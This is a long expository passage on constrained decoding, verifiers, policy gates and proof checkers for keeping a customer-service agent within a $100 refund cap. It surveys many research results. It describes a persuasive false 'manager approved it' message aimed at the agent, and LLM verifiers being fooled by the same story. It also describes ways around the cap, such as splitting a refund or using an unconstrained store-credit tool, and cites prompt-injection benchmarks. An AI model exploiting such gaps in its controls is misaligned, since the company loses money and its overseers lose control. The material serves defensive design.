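A vote over five samples can still approve a forbidden 400-dollar refund, because all five can contain the same mistake. Constrained generation blocks, at each step as the model writes, every token that would make the output break a formal rule, so no sample can contain that refund. Unlike top-k and top-p sampling, which remove only improbable tokens, it blocks a forbidden token even when that token is the most probable.

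### From a schema to a mask

The company first writes the rule in a form that a program can check. For a tool call, this is usually a JSON schema. JSON is a text format for data with named fields, such as `{"action": "refund", "amount": 40}`, and a schema lists the fields an object must have and the values each may take. For other kinds of text, such as program code, the company can write a grammar, which is a set of rules for building every valid text from smaller parts.

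Software then compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each piece of text it reads. The text is valid if the machine ends in an accepting state. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, can handle fixed formats and lists of allowed values. Brackets nested to any depth require a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets still open.

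While the model writes, the software repeats four steps for each token:

1. It runs the automaton on the text so far.
2. It finds every token after which a valid output is still possible.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.
4. It draws one of the remaining tokens, or takes the most probable one under greedy decoding.

Let c be the text so far and A(c) the set of tokens found in step 2. The new probability of token k, in the form given by Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, is

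q(k|x, c) = p(k|x, c) / Σ p(j|x, c) if k is in A(c), and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all tokens j in A(c). This procedure is called masking. Programs typically do it by setting the logits of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, since no finite logit makes a probability zero. The token that ends the output is allowed only when the text so far is already complete and valid.

Step 2 is the hard one, because a model's tokens do not match the units of a grammar. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) explains that one token may contain a whole unit such as "true", part of one such as "tru", or several at once such as "}]". Vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each from scratch would take seconds per step, so practical systems do much of the checking in advance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that enforcing a JSON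 format on a recent version of vLLM caused a slowdown of only 1.05 to 1.27 times.

### A refund tool that stops at $100

Suppose the refund tool accepts two kinds of object. One has the action "escalate" and no amount. The other has the action "refund" and an amount from a list of the whole numbers 1 to 100.

For simplicity, assume each digit is a separate token. When the agent reaches the amount, it can write any digit from 1 to 9. After a 4, it can write another digit or close the object. After 40, it can only close the object, because no number on the list starts with 400. After 10, it can add one more 0, and after 100 it must close the object. If the vocabulary has a single token for "400", the software blocks that token from the start.

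A finished call therefore cannot contain an amount above $100, because the output can end only when it is valid, and every token the software allows leaves at least one valid output reachable. This holds for any model weights, temperature or random seed. The set A(c) stays the same even if a customer changes the logits by writing that a manager has already agreed by phone. Rounding errors on a busy server can only change which allowed token the model picks.

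For this rule, the agent meets the support standard on every input, including untested messages. Testing alone could only bound the rate of breaches. The guarantee depends on the rule being correct and the software working.

A rule that limits an amount to three characters would not limit the refund, because JSON allows numbers such as 9e9, which means nine billion. The grammar must include an action such as "escalate", because otherwise an agent that has started a refund call has no valid way to finish it except by paying something. The cap applies to each call separately, so the agent can still split a 180-dollar refund into two of 90 dollars.

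### Exceptions in a commercial service

Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* describes two ways to constrain its Claude models. JSON outputs make the model's reply follow a schema, and strict tool use does the same for the inputs the model sends to a tool. The refund agent needs strict tool use. Anthropic says these features guarantee compliance with the schema, but lists several exceptions.

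The most obvious way to cap refunds in a JSON schema is the "maximum" keyword, but Anthropic's grammars do not support it. A request that contains it returns an error, which is safe. But most of Anthropic's software helpers remove the keyword before sending the schema and put the limit in the field's description, where it is only a hint to the model. Some helpers check the finished output against the original limit, but at least one does not. An engineer who writes "maximum: 100" could therefore wrongly believe that the grammar enforces the cap. Listing the permitted amounts avoids this problem, because the grammar enforces lists of values.

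Refusals and truncated outputs can also break the schema. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches its token limit, it may be incomplete. In both cases, the response includes a stop reason that the company's software can check. Neither case leads to a refund above $100 if the software discards incomplete calls, but either could leave a promised claim unfiled.

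In another exception, Claude may return one of a schema's permitted text values with different capitalization, and the response has no error or special stop reason to indicate the change. The company's software should therefore treat "Escalate" and "escalate" as the same action.

Some schemas are too complex to compile. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. Tools not marked as strict remain unconstrained, so an agent with a strict refund tool and a non-strict store-credit tool could still give away $400 in credit.

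Other services have different limits. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of six constrained-generation systems on ten thousand real-world schemas, in which support for schema features varied substantially. It adds that vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. A company that changes its model provider should therefore check that its refund cap is still enforced.

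### Bugs and what researchers have proved

The guarantee also depends on the masking software, which can contain bugs. According to Bhat and colleagues, a 2025 study by Park and others found errors in several published systems. Some produced outputs that broke the grammar, and others blocked valid tokens. XGrammar, a widely used system, failed to compile one of the test grammars and got stuck or crashed while generating with other grammars.

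Park and others proposed a more systematic design called GreatGramma, but its published version had a bug too. Bhat and colleagues found it while proving the design correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For example, a rule might allow any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", so that "a", "aba" and "ababa" are valid. After reading "ab", the automaton returns to its starting state. GreatGramma allowed the output to end in that state, so it could stop at "ab", which is invalid. The fix adds a separate starting state that the automaton never returns to.

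Bhat and colleagues then proved that the corrected checker is sound, meaning that every token it allows keeps a valid output possible, and complete, meaning that it allows every such token. They also proved that the checker lets the output end exactly when the text is valid. They believe this is the first machine-checked proof of this kind for a complete grammar-constrained algorithm.

The proof assumes that every character is also a token, and that neither the automaton that groups characters into units nor the one that checks the grammar has dead ends. It also assumes that the grammar has a separator, such as a newline, that ends any unit before it and otherwise has no effect. Python and the data format YAML may not meet this condition, because spaces and line breaks carry meaning in them. The researchers showed that a simple JSON-like language satisfies all the assumptions.

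The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a company's schema into automata, or the code that Anthropic and other vendors run. The verified version also includes an exponential-time search, because the researchers wrote it to be easy to prove correct rather than fast.

### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking can also make the model choose valid outputs that it would otherwise rarely produce. It checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

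*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. This makes 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all 32 possible strings are equally likely. If we keep only the valid ones, each should have a probability of 1/17.

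Masking allows both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, it can write only more 0s. The string 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a formula for the correct probabilities. Let h(c) be the chance that the model, writing freely after the text c, ends with a valid output. The probability of the next token k should then be

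p(k|x, c) · h(ck) / h(c)

where ck is the text c followed by k. In the example, h is 17/32 at the start. After a first 0, it is 1/16, because all four remaining digits must be 0. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 · (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

The same effect appears with real models. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a code model on completing a program that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Without masking, the model's most likely completion was `matrix_rank` (57%), a function which that version no longer has. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, came second (19%). With masking, the model wrote `matrix_power`, which computes something else, 58% of the time, up from 0.2%. The mask let the model begin with "matrix", because other valid functions start that way, but then blocked "rank", so the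 model had to finish the name differently.

Something similar could happen with the persuasive refund request. Suppose the unconstrained model proposes a $400 refund in 51.9% of samples, a refund of $100 or less in 0.1%, and escalation in 48%. If we kept only the valid proposals, about 0.2% of them would be refunds. With masking, the model still starts a refund 52% of the time, because small refunds are valid. It then writes a 4 and a 0, can't write the second 0, and usually pays $40. The agent keeps its commitment, but the company often pays a refund the model would almost never have proposed without masking.

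### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right probabilities, but it takes 1/h attempts on average, where h is the chance that a free output is valid. That means about two attempts for the binary strings, but 1,000 for a rule that the model follows once in 1,000 outputs.

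Grammar-aligned decoding (Park and others, 2024) uses masking to produce each output, records where the model's likely continuations turned out to be invalid, and makes the tokens leading there less probable in later outputs. The probabilities of its early outputs are still distorted. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps a similar record but uses rejection sampling for each output, so every accepted output has the right probability.

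AdapTrack can go back and change tokens it has already written. In the PyTorch example, ruling out `matrix_rank` as invalid lowers the correct probability of starting with "matrix" from 60% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.9%, and otherwise returns to that point and picks another token.

Monte Carlo methods approximate the right distribution through repeated random sampling. One kind starts with a valid output, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. Another extends several partial outputs in parallel and gives more weight to those to which the model assigns higher probability. Both need many more calls to the model.

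Özgü and colleagues tried to avoid repeating this work with a method called SHIM. They let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and recorded which were valid. They used these records to train a small statistical model that estimates the chance of a valid ending from the automata's current state and the next token. During generation, SHIM uses this estimate to adjust the probabilities of the allowed tokens. It never allows a blocked token, so the guarantee still holds.

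The tests of SHIM used Mistral-7B, an older open-weight model, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers and on four SQL database queries. The distortion figures are KL divergences averaged over the 14 grammars. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they match.

| Method | Distortion | Seconds per formula | Seconds per SQL query |
|---|---|---|---|
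| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 | 3.86 |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | 0.35 | 16.62 | 80.44 |
| SHIM (logistic regression) | 0.04 | 2.52 | 4.78 |

Grammar-aligned decoding had only 100 samples per grammar to learn from, so these results do not show what it would achieve with more. Even so, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output with the full SQL grammar. In a smaller timing test, Monte Carlo sampling was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM, and constrained adaptive rejection sampling took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to produce its first valid output.

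SHIM requires separate training for each combination of model and grammar. It also did not always help, and on one of the SQL queries it distorted the output more than masking did.

Tuccio and colleagues instead retrain the language model on outputs that it generates under the grammar. They reward outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. This improved scores by 9.8 points on average over greedy decoding with the same mask, and it requires no extra computation when the model is in use. However, the method is designed to improve outputs, not to reproduce the original model's probabilities.

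Exact correction is easier for diffusion language models, which predict many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Within one step, they predict the token at each position independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that its algorithm can then sample from exactly the right distribution for any rule that a finite automaton can express.

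All these corrections are meant to restore the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs. If the model gives a wrong but valid output a higher probability than a correct one, a perfect correction leaves the wrong output more probable.

### Valid outputs with the wrong content

An output can follow its schema and still be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested this by having four open-weight models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON objects. A program checked whether each object followed the schema and whether it exactly matched the correct order. It also counted unsafe acceptances, such as accepting an order that conflicted with a customer's allergy or included an item the restaurant did not sell.

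| Model, with the schema enforced | Valid | Correct | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy. Enforcing the schema reduced unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma, but made no statistically reliable difference for the other two.

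A stricter schema could have prevented some of these errors. Qwen accepted a burger with pineapple, which was not an available extra. A grammar that listed the extras for each dish would have made that order impossible, although the model might then have ordered a plain burger instead of asking the customer. The allergy problem is harder to prevent, because an output grammar does not cover what the customer said.

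Enforcing a schema can also coincide with lower accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small models, with up to 3 billion parameters. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the lost correct answers had been in invalid JSON, which made them of little use to software. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

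On a calendar task, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid objects for all 200 requests, whether Ray enforced the schema or only asked for it in the prompt. But 91.5% of the meetings were correct when Ray only asked for the schema, and 48.0% were correct when Ray enforced it. Nearly all of the additional errors were wrong durations. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a valid calendar entry for 180 minutes.

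Blocking invalid outputs cannot explain this drop. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by a number no greater than one, so it never makes a valid output less likely. Since the correct meetings were already valid, masking should have left them at least as common. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for example about spacing or field order, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

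*Inference for Reasoning Models* also found that the effect depends on the model. Asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy on mathematics problems by only a few points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test of tool calls, enforcing a schema did not change how often Llama and Mistral-7B chose the right call, because their calls were already valid. Mistral also called a tool in 54% of cases where it should not have called one.

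In another study, constraints made small models more accurate. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Enforcing the schema made every output valid and, with XGrammar, raised the content score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 77% to 99%. It also eliminated type errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number.

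Restricting tokens did not fix errors of understanding. One task required the model to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, which the schema allowed because it required just one call. The Llama model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

These tests used small or older models, and today's leading models probably make fewer such mistakes. The schema would not stop the remaining mistakes. It can make the refund agent file a claim in the right format, but the claim may still contain another customer's account number.

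### Commitments that fit into a grammar

A grammar can enforce a commitment about the form of a single output. It can cap an amount, restrict the agent to a list of actions, require certain fields, add a fixed legal notice to every letter or ban an exact phrase. But it can't block every promise of a large refund, because there are endless ways to word one. The agent's tool call may therefore stay within the cap while the agent tells the customer in a message that $400 is on the way.

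Grammars are less useful for performance commitments. A schema can require a call to the claim-filing tool whenever the agent answers a certain kind of request, but it cannot make the agent run tomorrow morning or make the tool succeed. It also cannot reliably link a promise in free text to a tool call, because the automaton does not recognize which sentences are promises. The company could have its own software write "We have filed your claim" only after the filing succeeds, but the agent would also have to stop writing free-text messages about claims.

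Some rules depend on the situation. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a system that adapts its grammar to the current context during generation. For the refund agent, the grammar could list only the current customer's order numbers. When a rule depends on facts the software does not have before the agent writes, a program has to check the finished output instead.

Other rules relate distant parts of an output. In a program, for instance, a variable must have the right type wherever it appears. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that pushdown automata are too weak to enforce rules like this. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends constrained generation to some of these rules by analyzing all the programs that an unfinished text could still become.

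Their introductory example is a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", their system blocks another plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 one of the terms. It still allows another 2, because the text could become the valid sum "1+221". The researchers used the same method to enforce type rules in part of the TypeScript programming language and to generate programs equivalent to a given one. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid completion exists, so users have to supply rules that narrow down the possibilities, sometimes only approximately.

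*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) passes such questions to a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples. The paper uses this method to stop models from writing C programs that could divide by zero or use an invalid memory address. If the unfinished program contains `16 / num` and `num` could be zero at that point, no later code can fix the error, so the system must block the division. The refund agent could use a similar rule to keep the total of several refunds in one output below the price of the order.

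The guarantee depends on the solver, which sometimes cannot reach an answer. The system can then either block the token, which is safe but may rule out a valid program, or continue and check again later.

Blocking too many tokens can make a model's output worse. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a TypeScript type checker that rejects some valid programs because it does not support the whole language. With Qwen-2.5-32B at a low temperature, 72.3% of programs passed their tests with the checker, compared with 82.3% without it. When the checker blocked a normal continuation, models often wrote improbable code until they ran out of time or tokens. In separate experiments with syntax rules, a complete checker improved results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one.

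An incomplete checker never lets a forbidden refund through, so it can safely enforce the refund limit. But if it blocks the only correct way to write a claim, the agent can't file that claim.

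## Checking an output before it takes effect

A verifier accepts or rejects a model's proposed output or tool call before it takes effect. The verifier can be an ordinary program or another model. Unlike a grammar, which blocks tokens while the output is still incomplete, a verifier checks the finished output and can use facts such as whether a manager approved a refund. The software that enforces a grammar usually has no record of such facts.

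When the check rejects an output, the system can have the model try again, use a safe default such as refusing the refund, or pass the case to a person. Tang and colleagues used retries when they had models rewrite empty promises. Retrying can bring back part of the risk that the check removed.

### Violations that pass the check

Let v be the probability that the model proposes a violation. The verifier misses a violation with probability m and wrongly rejects an acceptable output with probability f. It therefore accepts a violation with probability vm and an acceptable output with probability (1 − v)(1 − f). The share of accepted outputs that break the commitment is

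vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f))

With v = 2%, m = 5% and f = 2%, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9604), or about 0.1%. The check lowers the violation rate from one in 50 to about one in 960. It also rejects 3.9% of all proposals, and about half of those rejections are mistakes.

The check helps less on messages where the agent fails most often. The agent approves the persuasive refund request from the discussion of greedy decoding in 52% of samples, and with the same verifier, 5.2% of accepted outputs are unauthorized refunds. The miss rate m may also be higher for this message, because a story about a manager's phone call that leads the agent to approve the refund may lead a verifier that is itself a language model to accept the approval. If m rises to 50%, 36% of accepted outputs are unauthorized refunds.

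### Why retries do not remove them

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying cannot lower the probability that a verifier passes a wrong output, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power is available.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer, and the same reasoning works for violations. Let s = vm + (1 − v)(1 − f) be the chance that the verifier accepts a single proposal. If the system stops at the first accepted proposal and makes at most N attempts, the chance that a violation takes effect is

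(vm/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

For N = 1, the probability that a bad output takes effect is vm. As N grows, it rises toward vm/s, the share of violations among accepted outputs, because each further attempt makes it more likely that some output takes effect, including a bad one.

The table shows the chance of an unauthorized refund with m = 5% and f = 2%, if a manager takes over after the last rejected attempt.

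| Share of proposals that break the limit | One attempt | Up to ten attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 52% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 38% | 83% |

In the last row, the agent almost always proposes the forbidden refund, so the verifier keeps rejecting it until it approves one by mistake. A company that hands the case to a manager after one rejection keeps the risk at 5%.

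Stroebl and colleagues found this effect on programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of up to 8. Even when they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. An unauthorized refund may cost the company much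 more than a quick answer is worth, which is a reason to allow few retries.

Adding checks does not always help. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Extra verdicts lower the best achievable accuracy when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, as they did here. But on GPQA's science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The company would have to measure which case applies to its own agent.

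It would also have to repeat the measurement after changing the agent's model. In Iyengar's data, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, passed the HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have more errors among their accepted programs, because GPT-4o also wrote far fewer wrong programs. But if m, the share of wrong programs that pass, was measured on the old model, it may be much too low for its replacement.

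Wrong rejections matter most when an agent gets only one attempt. Given one attempt per task, an agent that fixes software bugs solved 32.5% of its tasks without a verifier and 25.1% with a verifier, because the verifier rejected correct fixes. A claims agent with a similar verifier would fail to file some claims it had prepared correctly.

### A second model that reads the conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second language model between a customer-service agent and its tools. The second model checks every call that would change something, such as a booking or a cancellation, and ignores calls that only look up information. It reads the conversation, the company's written policy and a checklist for the tool, which a language model generated from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or unmet, then either passes the call or blocks it with advice,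 for example that the agent must still offer insurance.

The researchers tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the same model as both agent and checker in each test. Of the 50 tasks, 24 require the agent to refuse a request and 26 to carry out an action correctly. They compared it with ToolGuard, which uses code that a language model writes from the policy. This code reads the details of the proposed call but not the conversation. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in all four runs.

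| Agent | Verifier | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 |

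With ToolGuard, Sonnet no longer reliably passed eight of the 13 action tasks it had passed reliably before. Kang and colleagues attribute this to ToolGuard blocking legitimate calls. PolicyGuard caused no such loss, and it blocked about half as often as ToolGuard. PolicyGuard's overall improvement is statistically reliable when results for the three agents are pooled, but not for every agent individually.

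The verifier needed to read the conversation. With a simpler verifier that had no checklist, the agent succeeded in 27 of 104 runs on action tasks when the verifier could read it and in none when it could not. Without the conversation, the verifier could not tell whether a customer had confirmed a booking. Refusals improved slightly, because blocking everything also blocks violations.

Each agent's perfect score on the refusal tasks comes from 96 runs on only 24 different requests. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Results were worse on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard passed only 21 of 43 refusal tasks in all four runs.

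A check on the final tool call can come too late. In telecom support, for example, an agent must diagnose, instruct and check in a fixed order, and it may skip a step long before it tries to change anything. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the steps that the policy requires. A language model generates the graph, which the researchers checked by hand but did not edit. Each time the customer writes, a verifier model finds the first step that the agent has not completed and tells the agent to do it next.

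With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks passed in all four runs rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over the airline, retail and telecom domains. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. On telecom tasks that require an action, it rose from 4% to 55%, compared with 3% for PolicyGuard. An agent that has promised to file a claim would probably benefit more from this kind of guidance than from a verifier that only blocks bad tool calls.

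PolicyGuide is less suitable for enforcing a refund limit. It removes the first unauthorized call after each customer message and sends the agent advice, but then stops blocking until the customer writes again. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 24 airline refusal tasks, GPT 5.4 passed 22 in all four runs with PolicyGuide and all 24 with PolicyGuard.

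### Turning a written policy into code

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to write the rules but not to apply them. People first write a list of conditions that a program can test, such as whether the customer has confirmed. The model then links sentences in the company's policy to these conditions and to the tools those sentences concern. It does this five times, and the system keeps the links that appear in a majority of runs. When the agent proposes a tool call, an ordinary program called a gate applies the rules to it in microseconds.

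Each rule has an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until its condition holds. The two types can therefore give different results when information is missing. If no manager has answered a request for a large refund, a rule that forbids the refund when a manager has said no lets it through, while a rule that requires a manager's approval blocks it.

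The gate takes its facts only from the results of tools and from the customer's messages. It never relies on what the agent writes. Suppose the company has one rule that refunds above $100 need an approval from its approval tool, and another that every refund needs the customer's confirmation. A 400-dollar request would then go through these steps:

1. The customer asks for $400 back and writes that a manager has agreed by phone. The first rule accepts approvals only from the approval tool, so its condition is still unmet.
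2. The agent looks up the order. No rule covers this tool, so the gate lets the call through and records the result.
3. The agent writes that the manager has approved the refund and calls the refund tool. The gate finds no approval on record and blocks the call. It returns an error with the rule's identifier and the policy sentence.
4. The agent asks for approval through the proper tool. A manager grants it, and the gate records the tool's result.
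5. The customer confirms the amount, the agent calls the refund tool again, and the gate lets the call through.
6. The gate marks the confirmation as used. If the payment fails and the agent wants to retry, it has to ask the customer again.

The company should write its first rule so that a manager's approval also expires after one refund. Otherwise the agent could pay out $400 several times on the same approval. Because the gate keeps a record of earlier calls, its rules, unlike a grammar for single calls, could also total the refunds on an order and block the second half of a $180 refund that the agent has split in two.

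### Mistakes in the rules

Many of the rules the language model wrote did not work. In the retail policy, it turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the only two tools that could authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past this point. NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off in a separate experiment, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not function.

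A rule can also run without error but misstate the policy. A telecom policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company sends them. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

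The researchers tested the finished gate on τ²-bench with a small open-weight agent and measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline rate without the gate is high partly because the researchers required a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline rate is 36.8% without the gate and still 2.6% with it.

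With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks. The share of tasks it passed in all five runs rose from 20% to 32%, though an increase of this size could be due to chance. The gains in the share passed in every run were statistically reliable for two, three and four runs. The retail agent's success did not change significantly.

Most of the remaining violations came from missing or incomplete rules. On retail tasks, 21 of the 40 violations fell under two policy clauses that the compiled rules did not cover. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go, and the gate let the agent send money to the wrong card. One other call is harder to explain, because the gate admitted it in the live test but blocked it in a replay of the conversation.

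The gate also blocked some legitimate requests. The airline's policy bans flight changes on basic-economy tickets but allows cabin upgrades. Both go through the same tool, and the rule blocked that tool for every basic-economy ticket. The problem was much worse in some parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. In the banking part, the gate cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In other parts, success on ordinary tasks fell by up to 76 percentage points, because the rules block actions on any target that the user did not name, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target in a document.

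Yu and colleagues also built their own version of PolicyGuard's verifier and ran it with the same agent on the airline tasks. With a strong verifier model, it did about as well as the gate, but conversations took 74% longer. With a smaller model, the agent passed 16% of the tasks in all five runs, half the share it passed with the gate.

Other systems use formal logic. Winston and others have people translate a policy into logical formulas with a language model's help, and a solver tests every call against the formulas. VeriGuard has a language model write the checking code, and a second program proves that the code meets a formal contract. PCAS, now called FORGE, translates the policy into the logic language Datalog. It raised the number of successful runs on six selected airline and retail tasks from 52 to 88 out of 90.

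These proofs and solvers establish what follows from the facts they receive, but those facts may be wrong. VeriGuard uses a language model to fill in the inputs of its verified code at each check. According to Kang and colleagues, PCAS's published airline policy uses keywords to decide what a customer has said. If the keyword list lacks "go for it", the policy treats a customer who gives that answer as not having confirmed.

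### Proof checkers

A sound verifier never accepts an output that breaks the rule it checks, so m = 0 and the share of violations among accepted outputs is zero for any v. The refund gate can be sound for the approval rule if its code is correct, its records are accurate and every refund passes through it. The agent then meets the support standard for that rule, even if a customer can persuade it to propose a forbidden refund every time.

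Retries are safe behind a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer, because they use only time and computation. If an attempt is wrong with probability v and the verifier rejects a right answer with probability f, the average number of attempts is 1 / ((1 − v)(1 − f)). A model that is right once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts on average if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and the accepted answer is as reliable as one from a much better model.

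Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers (Lean is one) as an example of such a verifier. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because, even if a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so it is very hard to get a false proof past it.

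In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used this combination on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Like any test, fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries.

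According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements that the program does not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements for Rocq, a widely used proof checker. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs total 180 million lines, a figure that Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) also reports. Because Rocq checks the proofs, nobody has to read them to trust the result, and it doesn't matter what temperature Claude used or how many attempts failed.

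The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that caused it to write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs. A faulty program cannot be correctly proved safe, so a sound checker would have rejected every attempted proof until the program was fixed.

The proven statements may not be the ones that users need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific ways into the libraries and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers build into their code. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library with such a proof can still return a wrong answer, and compiling it for a different processor produces different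 machine code, which the proof does not cover.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about AI-written proofs in general. A checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and as proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. A company could prove that its gate blocks every refund call above $100 without an approval. The proof would be valid even if the company had forgotten about split refunds or a store-credit tool that bypasses the gate.

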